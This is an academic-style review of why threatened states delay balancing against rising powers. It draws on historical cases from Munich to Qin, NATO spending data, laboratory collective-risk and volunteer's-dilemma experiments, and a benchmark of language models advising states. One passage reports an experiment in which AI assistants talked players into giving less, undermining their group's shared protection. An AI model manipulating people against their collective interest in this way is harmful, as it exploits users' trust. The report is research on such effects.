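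The case for fighting in 1938 also has a serious weakness. A seven-to-one advantage matters only if the stronger army attacks, and Cadogan doubted that the French meant to. In September 1939 they made a few weak probes towards the German line while Poland fell, and they might well have done as little for Czechoslovakia. Germany would then still have captured much of Czechoslovakia's industry, though after losing men and tanks in a hard fight, and Britain would have faced the rest of the war with weaker air defences. On balance 1938 looks the better moment for the coalition, but this depends on French generals attacking even though all their plans were defensive.

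### What one case can prove

Historians' views of Chamberlain have changed with the available sources and the circumstances. Wartime critics and Churchill's memoirs presented him as weak and deluded. In 1967 the British government cut the period for which its records stayed closed from fifty years to thirty. Historians could then read the warnings Chamberlain had received from the Treasury and the chiefs of staff, and some became more sympathetic to him. As Evans summarises the debate in *Chamberlain and Appeasement*, David Dilks and others thought appeasement was realistic for a country with a depressed economy, few allies and a hostile public. R. A. C. Parker and others answered that Chamberlain was too cautious about rearming, overestimated German strength and manipulated public opinion in favour of his policy.

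If Chamberlain helped to create the public mood that held him back, as Parker charges, theories about domestic limits cannot use that mood to fully explain what he did. But memories of 1914–18 would have made voters reluctant anyway, and the archives cannot show how they would have responded to a prime minister who asked more of them.

The case is also a poor test of the theories, because scholars built several of them with it in mind and their explanations should be expected to fit. Waltz used it to illustrate buck-passing, Posen studied it closely, and Christensen and Snyder designed their theory to account for both this case and 1914. Most of the proposed causes were also present at the same time, so any of them could predict a slow response. Comparing decisions within the case, such as France's opposite choices in 1938 and 1939, is more informative because many of the background causes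 stayed roughly the same.

Political leaders have drawn on the case even more heavily than scholars. Jeffrey Record, in *Appeasement Reconsidered* (2005), writes that no historical event has had more influence on American decisions to use force since 1945. Eden, who had resigned as Chamberlain's foreign secretary in February 1938, was Britain's prime minister when Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal in 1956. He compared President Nasser's move to Hitler's early ones, joined France and Israel in attacking Egypt, and had to withdraw under American pressure.

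## How often coalitions form in time: centuries of cases and alliance data

Many theories of why states respond late to a rising power grew out of the 1930s, so a better test is to count how states responded over several centuries. The political scientists Jack Levy and William Thompson did this for the European great powers from 1495, just after a French invasion of Italy drew them into a single system of rivalries.

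### When European powers joined forces

*Hegemonic Threats and Great-Power Balancing in Europe* (2005) looked for alliances of two or more great powers against whichever state was strongest on land, measuring strength mainly by army size. It found a strong tendency to balance only when the strongest state held about a third or more of the great powers' combined military strength. Levy and Thompson (2007), in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, summarized this result as showing that great powers systematically balanced against land powers that came close to dominating Europe, but not against weaker leading states.

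Waiting that long is risky because more states are needed to outmatch a rising power as it grows. Suppose it faces four others of equal strength. While it has less than a third of the five states' combined strength, any two of the others can outmatch it. Between a third and about 43 per cent, it takes three, and from there to a half it takes all four. Beyond a half, even the four together are weaker. Two willing states may therefore be enough at first, but a few years later a single state that passes the buck can leave the rest too weak.

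The European count supports the claim that great powers usually resist a would-be hegemon, but it is weaker evidence on whether they do so in time. It treats a state as a serious threat only once the state holds a third of the total, by which point early resistance has failed or never happened. It therefore misses cases in which neighbours armed early and kept a state below that threshold, which makes successful balancing look rarer than it was. A list of treaties also cannot distinguish allies who fought hard from allies who barely helped, so it would count even a weak commitment, such as the 1935 Franco-Soviet pact, as a coalition against Germany.

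### Why sea powers met less resistance

Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, made the same kind of count for the world's leading naval power over the last five centuries. Coalitions against it were much less frequent. The more naval strength one state held, the fewer and smaller the coalitions against it, and other great powers allied with it more often than against it. Levy and Thompson therefore do not find it puzzling that no coalition formed against the United States after the Cold War.

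Their explanation is that sea powers care more about access to markets than about taking territory from other great powers. This fits Walt's view that states respond to threat and not to power alone, since a navy can ruin a rival's trade but cannot occupy its capital. However, the count covers only great powers. Britain was far more dangerous to Indian rulers than to Austria, and a study that included those rulers would make sea powers look more threatening.

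A less reassuring reading of the result is that a state growing through trade and distant bases may alarm nobody until others depend on its markets and protection. States could then have allied with the leading sea power out of contentment, dependence, or a hope of profiting by joining the winner, and treaty counts cannot distinguish these motives.

### Outside Europe

Almost all of this evidence comes from Europe and the world that Europeans dominated. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) collects case studies of the ancient Middle East under Assyria, the Greek cities and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, ancient China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. A companion article, *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007), draws on the same research.

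They counted an action as balancing only if its purpose was to check a state that might dominate the whole system. They classed an alliance with that state against a local rival as bandwagoning, even if the ruler who made it saw it as defensive. In their cases, one state came to dominate "over and over again".

Assyria's neighbours sometimes united against it and sometimes sought its help against each other. In 853 BCE about a dozen rulers from Syria and the surrounding region fought the Assyrians at Qarqar, and seem to have delayed their advance for some years. In the 730s BCE the kings of Damascus and Israel wanted Judah to join them against Assyria, but Judah's king, Ahaz, asked Assyria for help against them. Assyria destroyed Damascus and Israel within about a dozen years, and Judah survived as its dependant.

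Kaufman and colleagues give several reasons why resistance may come too late. Stopping a hegemon is a collective good, so states tend to contribute too little to it, as Olson and Zeckhauser's theory predicts. A rising power can make this worse by offering one neighbour a share of another's land. Rulers may also struggle to tell which rival will become the greatest danger, because most strong states would expand if they could. Around 200 BCE, for example, Rhodes and Pergamum asked Rome to help them against Macedon. Rome defeated Macedon and then the Seleucid empire, and soon no state in the Mediterranean could match it.

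Threatened states can copy a rival's army or tax system, but such reforms take power from people who will fight to keep it. Nobles who lead their own troops, for instance, may not want a royal army even if it would save the kingdom. A rising state that has already made these changes has an advantage. If it can also tax and conscript the people it conquers, each victory makes the next one easier. An empire without able administrators may gain only rebellious provinces that it must garrison.

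Rivals from outside the system may also stop a rising power. Russia and the United States were once on the edge of European politics, and both later helped defeat states that might have dominated the continent. Some of Europe's success in avoiding domination may therefore have come from the arrival of newcomers rather than from prompt action by the threatened neighbours.

These cases are strong evidence against the idea that balances always form, but they do not give a reliable rate of failure. Scholars know most about the empires that won and left monuments and archives. A long-lived empire also fills centuries of the record, though it may have needed only one period of weak resistance to become established. And a state may win despite early and vigorous opposition. Summarizing his review in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (Duck of Minerva, 2009), Nexon accepts that a weak form of the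 theory may survive, in which states do balance but a balance does not necessarily result.

### How Qin conquered its rivals

Of these failures, ancient China's is the best documented for studying delay. In the fourth century BCE, Qin was a fairly weak state on the western edge of a group of warring kingdoms. By 221 BCE it had conquered its six main rivals: Chu, Han, Qi, Wei, Yan and Zhao. Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* traces the conquest to reforms that began in 356 BCE.

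Qin gave land to all registered men and taxed away almost everything they produced beyond what they needed to live. It introduced universal conscription and rewarded successful soldiers with land and honours, while those who fled or surrendered risked torture and death. Officials appointed for ability replaced the nobility, and their authority reached down to individual households. Other kingdoms had tried most of these measures before, but Qin applied them more thoroughly.

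| Year BCE | What Qin did | What its rivals did |
|---|---|---|
| 356 | Began its reforms | Several were stronger than Qin |
| 341 | Captured Wei's commander at a peace meeting | Qi had just defeated Wei and become the leading power |
| 330s–320s | Continued to expand | Some proposed a common alliance against Qin |
| 312 | Promised Chu land if it left its alliance with Qi, then handed over a hundredth of it | Chu broke with Qi, attacked Qin twice and lost |
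| 293 | Destroyed the best troops of Han and Wei | Both ceased to be great powers |
| 284 | Encouraged an alliance against Qi | The alliance crushed Qi |
| 279 | Took the western half of Chu | Zhao made peace with Qin, leaving it free to attack |
| 260 | Bribed Zhao's officials to remove an able commander, then won a crushing victory | Zhao fought for its survival |
| 257 | Held about half the territory in the system | The six together could no longer match Qin |
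| 247 | Spread a rumour that the allied commander wanted Wei's throne | An alliance defeated Qin, then broke up |
| 236–221 | Conquered all six | Each fought alone |

Between 356 and 221 BCE, by Hui's count, Qin started fifty-one wars that involved at least one great power. The six rival kingdoms formed an alliance in response only eight times, and they fought one another in twenty-seven wars. The diplomat Zhang Yi told Qin's king that an alliance against Qin was hopeless because "even blood brothers fight over money". Qin defeated or broke up five of the eight alliances, and the other three beat it but did not do enough damage to stop its rise.

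The rivals' mistakes changed as Qin grew. At first they reasonably saw several states as threats. Qin did not catch up with Qi until 288 BCE, and it became unmistakably the most threatening state only after Qi's defeat four years later. Zhao then had a reason to resist and a strong army with a new cavalry, yet it made peace while Qin attacked Chu. By 257 BCE the others understood the danger but had lost much of the land and many of the men they needed. Qin killed defeated soldiers in large numbers partly to keep its enemies from recovering.

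Qin's rivals therefore had about twenty-seven years between the threat becoming clear and their combined strength falling short. Even after that, an alliance under a single commander drove Qin back to the Yellow River in 247 BCE. Hui thinks unification became more or less inevitable only after Qin got that commander dismissed.

Not every attack called for an alliance, so the count of eight responses to fifty-one wars may exaggerate the failure. It also covers only wars involving great powers, so it omits some of the fighting among kingdoms that had already lost that status. Many stories of bribed ministers and deceived kings come from later collections, whose compilers liked tales of clever tricks. The loss of territory and the frequent wars among the victims are firmer evidence than any single story.

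European rulers made many of the same mistakes but faced less capable aggressors. France and the Habsburgs, the strongest European powers of the sixteenth century, raised armies quickly by hiring expensive mercenaries, borrowing on ruinous terms and selling public offices. These methods left them close to bankruptcy and unable to make much use of what they conquered. Other European states could therefore respond late and survive. *Comparative analysis of the international systems of Ancient China and Modern Europe* (Vidal Pérez, 2024) offers a geographical explanation instead. Two systems are too few to decide between these explanations, especially since mountains and seas also affect what a government can tax and control.

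### Hiding from Napoleon

Revolutionary France made reforms much like Qin's, with universal conscription and taxation organised by the central state. But it did so suddenly and after overthrowing a king, so nobody could mistake it for an ordinary neighbour catching up. Hui argues that this provoked a stronger response than Qin's slow rise had.

The historian Paul Schroeder doubted that states responded to threats as realists expected. In *Historical Reality vs. Neo-realist Theory* (1994), he argued that European states had often tried to hide from a threat by staying neutral, ignoring it or seeking another state's protection. Others had joined the stronger side or tried to settle the problem through agreements that bound everyone. Prussia stayed out of the wars against France from 1795 to 1806, and Austria, Prussia, Russia and Spain were each allied with Napoleon for a time.

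Colin Elman and Miriam Fendius Elman replied for the realists in 1995 that Waltz's theory concerns the eventual outcome and allows states to try other responses first. France did finally face an overwhelming coalition and lose. Some of what Schroeder called hiding could also be buck-passing.

Both sides are partly right, because France faced many coalitions but seldom one that included all the other great powers. Austria and Russia fought Napoleon in 1805 while Prussia stayed neutral. Prussia went to war in 1806, after Napoleon had beaten Austria, and he destroyed most of its army before the Russians could help. When Austria fought again in 1809, Russia was formally on the French side. Austria, Prussia, Russia and Britain did not all fight France together until 1813. Counting coalitions would therefore show frequent balancing in these years, even though states that could have fought together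 let Napoleon defeat them in turn.

Some states had no useful way to resist. Schroeder mentions Denmark and Norway, which did not balance against Hitler in 1939–40. A small country that stays quiet because its army could not affect the result is hiding, not underbalancing. Studies that group all failures to join a coalition together will therefore make threatened states look more negligent than they were.

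### Testing whether allies free-ride

A state can join an alliance and still leave most of the work to others. Todd Sandler and his co-authors have tested Olson and Zeckhauser's theory on NATO for decades. In 1980, Sandler and John Forbes found that the link between a member's size and its burden weakened after the late 1960s. NATO had moved from relying mainly on American nuclear weapons to planning for a conventional war as well. Tanks and infantry protect the country where they are stationed more than distant allies, so members had more reason to pay for their own.

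In *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010*, Sandler and Hirofumi Shimizu found signs that richer members were again carrying a disproportionate share of the burden from 2004 onwards. NATO was then taking on missions far from Europe that few of its members could perform. Free-riding therefore seems to depend partly on what kind of defence an alliance provides, and need not grow steadily worse.

A country may also spend little for reasons unrelated to its allies. In *Free-riding in alliances* (2015), Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer allowed for this by comparing year-to-year changes in the smaller members' military spending with changes in American and Soviet spending during the Cold War. An ally responding to a growing enemy should spend more when the Soviet Union does, while a free-rider should do less, especially when the United States is already spending more. They found that most of the smaller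 members free-rode, but that a country's size did little to predict how much.

The finding supports the claim that allies rely on one another, and casts some doubt on the idea that small allies always exploit large ones. Even this test cannot show what ministers intended, because spending figures can be the same whether a parliament refuses to raise taxes or a cabinet counts on American help.

### NATO's European members after 2014

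Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in early 2014. That September, NATO's members agreed to aim to spend 2 per cent of national income on defence within a decade. Only the United States, Britain and Greece met that level at the time. According to NATO's figures, the European members and Canada together spent about 1.4 per cent in 2014, 1.7 per cent in 2021 and 2 per cent in 2024.

It took them ten years from Russia's seizure of Crimea to reach the spending level they had set themselves, and two years from its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Governments that had seen Crimea as a limited dispute had a respectable reason to spend slowly before 2022, though they had promised to do more. After the invasion, that view of Russian aims was much harder to defend. Germany announced a special fund of €100 billion within days, and in 2025 it changed its constitution to allow more borrowing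 for defence.

Spending figures can make the response lag look shorter than it was, because money takes time to become weapons. In March 2023 the European Union promised Ukraine a million artillery shells within a year, but by the deadline it could supply only about half of them. Governments had already recognised the danger and agreed to act, and the delay came largely from production and contracting.

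In 2025 NATO estimated that every member with armed forces would spend at least 2 per cent of GDP on defence that year. Its leaders agreed to spend 3.5 per cent on core military needs by 2035, plus 1.5 per cent on related needs such as infrastructure. Poland, which borders Ukraine and Russia, was already spending about 4.5 per cent. Spain, at the other end of the continent, was spending about 2 per cent and resisted the new target.

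This may have been buck-passing. Defense Priorities (2024), a think tank that favours a smaller American role abroad, argues that American dominance discourages allies from providing for their own defence. The rise in spending in 2025 fits this argument, because European governments had come to doubt American protection under Donald Trump. But the war in Ukraine was also in its fourth year, so we cannot tell from the timing whether the rise came from fear of Russia or fear of abandonment. The gap between Poland and Spain suggests that distance from Russia matters a great deal, even among countries with the same American guarantee.

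Low military spending does not prove underbalancing, because a country that spends 1.4 per cent of GDP may be spending enough if its allies are strong and work well together. In 2014 NATO's European members spent roughly three times as much as Russia at market exchange rates, though this overstates their advantage because Russia paid its soldiers and factories less and Europe divided its money among many separate forces. Only ministers' own papers could show whether they were counting on the United States to make up a shortfall.

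### Asian responses to China

China's neighbours have also moved slowly, although China has raised its military spending every year for about three decades. Japan kept its military spending near 1 per cent of national income until December 2022, when it announced a plan to reach 2 per cent by the 2027 financial year. A new prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, brought the target forward by two years in late 2025. The Philippines sought closer ties with China under Rodrigo Duterte from 2016, then gave American forces access to four more bases in 2023 under his successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr.

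David Kang, who wrote the East Asian chapter in the 2007 volume, interprets the region's low spending very differently. In *American Grand Strategy and East Asian Security in the Twenty-First Century* (2017), he shows that military spending in East Asia fell as a share of national income after the Cold War while China grew, and infers that most of China's neighbours do not greatly fear it. If he is right, they were not responding late, because they saw little danger. Japan's change of policy in 2022 counts against this for at least one important neighbour.

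American protection makes the evidence hard to interpret. The Cato Institute's *Security Threats in Contemporary World Politics* sets out the argument that China's neighbours are too weak to balance it without the United States. Defense Priorities maintains that geography makes Chinese expansion difficult and that other East Asian states can do most of the balancing. American help therefore either makes up for a weakness that Japan and others could not overcome themselves, as the first view implies, or lets them avoid balancing they could do, as the second implies. Most of these states are also separated from China by sea, which makes waiting safer for them than for Poland.

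Ships and submarines take longer to build than most land forces, so a late decision may do more harm at sea. Australia announced in September 2021 that it would acquire nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help. It plans to receive the first ones, bought from the United States, in the early 2030s and the first Australian-built ones in the early 2040s.

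## Laboratory experiments on people facing a shared danger

Researchers can rarely tell from treaties and spending figures why a government held back, because several possible causes are usually present at once. In a laboratory, they can change one cause and keep the rest the same. Most of the relevant experiments come from research on climate change and on bystanders who fail to help. The participants face much the same choice as threatened states, which can contribute now to avert a shared loss or wait in the hope that others will.

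### Paying to avert a shared loss

In a collective-risk game, a group must raise a target sum over several rounds or risk losing what its members have kept. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues introduced the game in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), using thirty groups of six students. Each student started with €40 and could give €0, €2 or €4 to a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost it all with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the group. Five of the ten groups facing a 90 per cent risk reached the target, compared with one of ten at 50 per cent and none at 10 per cent.

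The groups facing a low risk had little reason to pay. A player who gave a fair share kept €20 for certain. If nobody in a group gave anything, each player would keep an average of €36 at a 10 per cent risk, €20 at 50 per cent and €4 at 90 per cent, so paying was clearly better only at 90 per cent. Yet half of the groups at 90 per cent also failed, mostly by a small margin, so they paid nearly the full amount needed and were still not protected. The groups at 10 per cent gave about €73 on average, which was too little to protect them and was wasted if they meant to take the risk.

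The rules also limit how long a group can wait. A group that gives nothing in the first five rounds can reach €120 only if everyone gives the maximum in every remaining round. Hurlstone, White and Newell describe a later version of the game in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. Contributions in that version stayed fairly steady from round to round. When groups also had to reach a smaller target by the middle of the game, contributions peaked around then, dropped sharply and rose again. Groups with this extra target were modestly more likely to reach the final one.

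Some players do respond late. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports games with groups of three, seven and eleven players, some of which could exchange simple messages about their mood and prospects. Groups that could communicate kept contributing even when they were far behind. The more cooperative players raised their contributions as failure approached, while free-riders gave about as little at the end as at the beginning. Larger groups succeeded less often.

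Olson and Zeckhauser's theory implies that the richest players will carry most of the burden, since they have the most to lose. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* tested groups whose members started with between €20 and €60. The poorer players gave a larger share of their money than the richer ones, sometimes twice as large. Unlike the theory, the experiment had a fixed target, which gives players a sense of what each should pay. A rich player can give the same €20 as everyone else and feel that this is fair.

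Early habits can also persist. In another game that Hurlstone and colleagues describe, the software made three players give the maximum for three rounds while three others gave nothing, which left the second group richer. When the players could choose, the richer ones continued to give much less. Letting everyone announce a pledge made success far more likely, because the richer players could offer to make up the difference and the poorer ones were willing to believe them.

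### Not knowing where the danger point lies

Unlike the students in Milinski's game, who knew exactly how much would make them safe, threatened states seldom know how strong a rising power can become before they can no longer stop it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied this problem with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten tokens at 10 cents each and another ten at €1 each. Every token bought returned 5 cents to each group member, but if the group bought too few, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group total and pledged individual amounts, neither of which was binding.

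When the students knew that 150 tokens would make them safe, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. All ten did so when they knew the safe total but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. Groups cooperated much less when the safe total could lie anywhere between 100 and 200, buying 77 tokens on average, compared with 151 when the total was certain. Across the two sets of games with an unknown safe total, only four of twenty groups bought enough to have any chance of safety, and in all four cases the safe total turned out to be higher than what they had bought.

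Suppose a group has bought 120 tokens and the danger point is equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 200. One more token costs €1 and lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point. The buyer gains only 20 cents, 15 from the lower risk and 5 from the token's return. The ten members together gain €2, so the group should keep buying even though each member does better to stop.

Each token reduces the risk more when the range is narrower. By the same calculation, a €1 token is worth buying only if the range is less than about 16 tokens wide. Barrett and Dannenberg tested several ranges in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. The table shows their results, as Hurlstone and colleagues report them, alongside the value of one more token to its buyer.

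| Safe total | Value of one more €1 token to its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it completes the total | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

With only ten groups in each row, the percentages are rough, but success disappears where the calculation predicts. This suggests that threatened states may need to know when resistance will become impossible more than exactly how much damage the rising power would do. In the 2012 experiment, though, even the smallest possible loss was larger than the €6 each member had to spend to prevent it. If the danger might be trivial, doubts about its size can matter a great deal, as in Milinski's low-risk groups.

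The students were also less likely to keep their pledges when they did not know the safe total. When they knew it, 98 per cent bought at least as many tokens as they had pledged. In the games where only the safe total was uncertain, 82 per cent bought fewer. Those groups proposed 166 tokens on average, pledged 158 and bought 77. The students said afterwards that they had made proposals partly to encourage the others to contribute.

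Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether people contribute more when a warning arrives while there is still time to act. They put 240 people in groups of six, and each group had ten rounds to raise an unknown sum between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some groups unexpectedly learned that the sum lay between $84 and $156, and others that it lay between $108 and $132. The vaguer warning made no significant difference, but the more precise one raised contributions in the second half of the game. Groups that received the precise warning gave $124 on average, compared with $101 for groups without a warning. A group giving $124 would still fall short about one time in three. The groups with the precise warning had given nearly as much as the others before it arrived, so the experiment does not show whether a group that had done almost nothing could recover.

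### Persuading players to give less

A rising power also has reason to persuade its potential victims not to resist, as Qin did with bribes and rumours. *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (Møller, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion with 1,283 people recruited online, who played a five-round version of the collective-risk game in groups of about five. In each round, players received ten tokens and needed to give an average of six to avoid an 80 per cent chance of losing the rest. Some discussed each decision with an AI assistant that encouraged them to give more or less.

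Groups without an assistant met the target in 3.75 of the five rounds on average. Assistants that argued for giving more raised this to between 4.2 and 4.3, but most of the effect faded after the first round. Assistants that argued for giving less cut it to 2.54, or to 2.04 when they adapted their arguments to each player's attitude to sharing, and the harm lasted throughout the game.

The comparison exaggerates how much easier it is to persuade people to be selfish. The assistants arguing for selfishness suggested giving two or three tokens less, while the others typically suggested giving one more. Groups without an assistant also gave 6.3 tokens on average, just above what they needed, so a small drop was enough to make many groups fail. A coalition that is barely strong enough is similarly vulnerable, because an aggressor need only persuade one hesitant member to do a little less.

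### Waiting for a volunteer

*The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) tests the volunteer's dilemma with an experiment in which one, two or four bystanders watched another player lose money over time. The first to help paid a fixed cost and ended the losses. Most people helped immediately when alone. With two bystanders, most waited several seconds, and with four they waited longer.

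Yet victims received help sooner in the larger groups. About 30 per cent of the players never helped, so a victim with one bystander had about a 30 per cent chance of never being helped. With four bystanders, the chance that none of them would ever help was less than 1 per cent. This fits the earlier waiting games with private costs.

In *Dynamic Volunteer's Dilemmas over a Finite Horizon* (Otsubo and Rapoport, 2008), everyone's rewards shrank as time passed. Players volunteered earlier than the theory predicted, and more readily when volunteering cost less. They also differed greatly in how willing they were to free-ride. The groups mostly failed to reach the best outcome, in which one player volunteers at once and the others do not. *Volunteering a Public Service* tested a waiting contest between unequal players, who did not behave as though the theoretical solution was obvious to them.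 This casts doubt on Bilodeau and Slivinski's prediction that the player with the highest ratio of benefit to cost will volunteer immediately.

People wait longer when there is no penalty for delay. *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker 2018) summarises an experiment by Linda Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes to find a volunteer. About 84 per cent of the groups succeeded, but in two-thirds of these the volunteer came forward in the last moments. The other groups missed out on the benefit of having a volunteer, although everyone could see that time was running out.

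Kopányi-Peuker also tested much larger groups, with 648 people who each made a single decision. A volunteer paid €5 or €8, and everyone in the group received €10 if at least one person volunteered. At the lower cost, 31 per cent volunteered in groups of three, 20 per cent in groups of fifteen and 21 per cent in a group of 103. Diekmann's formula predicts about 5 per cent for fifteen people and under 1 per cent for 103. Every group of fifteen or more had at least one volunteer, while a third of the groups of three had none at the lower cost. In the largest group, more than twenty people paid when one volunteer would have been enough.

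Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, found even less effect of group size in a field experiment with more than 2,000 remote workers who were rating online comments for hate speech. Everyone on a team earned a €0.90 bonus if at least one member rated a second batch. Between 51 and 55 per cent volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. Workers who thought somebody else would probably volunteer were more likely to do so themselves, which is the opposite of buck-passing. But team size did matter when the researchers told workers that the extra ratings served no wider purpose.

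Together these experiments support the claim that individuals often delay when others could act, but they give little support to the broader claim that large groups fail because everyone waits for everyone else.

### Misjudging steady growth

Even a state that is willing to act may think it has more time than it does. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue series of numbers that grew by a constant factor. One series showed a pollution index rising over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148. At that rate, it would reach about 22,000 after another five years. People usually guessed far too low, and it was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give less than a tenth of the correct figure. Explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help, and neither did everyday experience of growth.

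This could delay resistance. Suppose a rising power has 1 unit of strength and doubles it every year, while its neighbours together have a constant 32. After three years it has 8 units, having gained 4 in the past year. An adviser who expects it to keep adding 4 a year will predict that it needs six more years to catch up, but it needs only two. If new weapons take three years to arrive, the neighbours are already too late to stay ahead, though the adviser thinks they can wait another three years before ordering.

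The bias matters much less when growth is slow. An economy that grows by 5 per cent a year is about 28 per cent larger after five years, and someone who adds 5 per cent of the original size each year will expect growth of 25 per cent. The experiment is therefore more relevant to sudden rearmament, or a technology that spreads by copying, than to the gradual rise of a large country. Participants were also asked for intuitive answers, whereas a government has staff who can do the calculation, though they may still fail to persuade ministers who judge the danger by its present size. Growth can level off, and a forecaster who assumes that doubling always continues will raise many false alarms.

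People can at least partly correct their misjudgment of exponential growth. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020) reports three studies that Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast ran in the United States in late March 2020, as COVID-19 was spreading rapidly. Participants tended to think of the growth as linear. Instructions that helped them avoid this mistake raised their estimates of the spread and their support for social distancing. The studies measured opinions, not later behavior, but they are better evidence than a number puzzle that misjudging growth affects what people will accept. Wagenaar and Sagaria's explanations had failed to improve guesses, so how people are corrected probably matters.

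### Joining against the strongest

In some experiments, people balanced readily. Edgar Vinacke and Abe Arkoff, in *An Experimental Study of Coalitions in the Triad* (1957), had thirty groups of three male students play a board game. Each player had a fixed strength, which multiplied every roll of the die. Any two could combine their strengths against the third if they agreed on how to divide the prize. When the strengths were 4, 3 and 2, the two weaker players joined forces in about two-thirds of the games. When the strengths were 4, 2 and 1, the strongest player could beat the other two combined, and players usually formed no coalition. Both results fit Waltz's expectation that weaker states will combine if together they are strong enough.

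Harold Kelley and A. John Arrowood objected in *Coalitions in the Triad* (1960) that the strengths of 4, 3 and 2 were misleading, because any two players could beat the third and the player with 4 had no real advantage. In their simpler version of the game, players' preference for joining the other weak player declined with experience. The original players may therefore have balanced against an apparent threat that they would have ignored if they had understood the game better.

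Joining forces was also unusually easy in these games. Players could make a deal in minutes, the deal took effect immediately, and nobody had to pay for arms. A player who stayed out got no share of the prize, whereas a state can benefit from a rival's defeat without helping. The experiment is good evidence that people can notice who is leading and join forces against that player, but it leaves out the burdens that make states want others to go first.

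### Fighting before power shifts

Dustin Tingley tested Powell's problem of shifting power in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011). Paid players repeatedly divided a resource while their bargaining strength changed, and Tingley varied the chance that the game would continue after each round. A higher chance of continuing led to more wasteful outcomes, as the theory predicts. Players who expected to meet again had more to lose from letting the other side grow stronger.

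The same calculation applies to Brill in the earlier example of a sudden jump in Aster's strength. Brill did better to fight at once when it valued each year at 95 per cent of the one before. If the dispute has only a 90 per cent chance of continuing each year, waiting is worth up to 568 to Brill and fighting is worth 560, so Brill waits. Michael McBride and Stergios Skaperdas also found more conflict when the future mattered more, in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (2014).

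*People don't put a high value on climate protection*, from the Max Planck Society, describes a variant of the collective-risk game in which players started with €40 each and groups that gave enough earned another €45 per person. Most groups succeeded when they received this bonus the next day, but every group failed when the money instead went towards planting trees that would mainly benefit later generations. Like Tingley's results, this supports Edelstein's argument that leaders who discount the distant future will put off resisting a rising power. It does not show whether resisting early would be wise, since Tingley's more patient players wasted more of what they were dividing.

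### What these games leave out

Experiments with small groups playing for modest stakes can show that one cause is enough to make people delay when nothing else changes. They cannot show how governments would behave in a crisis, and they provide little evidence of how often or how strongly that cause delays governments. A player may lose €15, whereas a government may lose its country, and fear of that loss could make it contribute more than any student would or make it more willing to appease. The games usually last an hour or less, so nobody has to build factories, and a player who waits cannot be conquered while the others are deciding. Unlike most players, ministers often know neither the rules nor what everyone stands to gain, but they can sign treaties, threaten one another and negotiate for months.

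Ministers also act for other people, a condition that *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* tried to reproduce with 630 students. In some games, groups of three elected a representative to play the collective-risk game for them and could replace that person before the next game. They tended to elect selfish players, who held back contributions and left the fairer representatives to make up almost all the shortfall. Everyone gained when the representatives reached the target, but the selfish ones and the people who elected them gained most.

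## Language models advising states and playing as rivals

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from vast amounts of human writing, including much about history and strategy. Researchers have asked these models what a threatened state should do, and have also had them play as states. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists several early simulations from 2023 and 2024, including one that replayed the world wars and another based on the board game Diplomacy. Models have since become far more capable, but the newer experiments still provide more evidence about escalation than about late responses to a rising power.

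### Advice on a multiple-choice test

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, tested seven models current in 2024 on 400 scenarios, 100 of which concerned alliances. In each alliance scenario, the model advised a state by choosing between two courses of action and answering with a single letter. All seven models recommended balancing more than 70 per cent of the time.

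The high rate of balancing partly reflects the benchmark's design, as Jensen and colleagues acknowledge. Every alliance scenario offered two options, one of which was balancing. The other was bandwagoning in 36 scenarios, buck-passing in 31, and an aggressive bid for dominance, which the benchmark calls power maximisation, in 33. A model that answered at random would balance half the time and pass the buck in about 16 per cent of scenarios. A model that passed the buck at every opportunity would do so in only 31 per cent.

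Offering an aggressive alternative raises the balancing rate further, because every model chose aggression less often than any other course. Suppose a model balances in 72 of 100 scenarios and bids for dominance in 2. Its other 26 answers must be buck-passing or bandwagoning, and only 67 scenarios offered either option. So a model that balances 72 per cent of the time overall may decline to resist in 39 per cent of the scenarios where it could buck-pass or bandwagon.

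Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro-002 chose balancing about 9 percentage points less often than Mixtral 8x22B, and it recommended buck-passing to China, Russia and Britain more often than the other models did. These differences may be due to chance, since Jensen and colleagues found statistically significant differences between models only in the escalation scenarios. Bandwagoning was often the second or third most common advice. Three of the seven models recommended it second most often to Russia, and all seven recommended it third most often to Britain. The benchmark defines bandwagoning as joining a strong power in the hope of sharing its gains, which is close to Schweller's use of the word, so the results are little evidence of whether models would advise a frightened state to give in.

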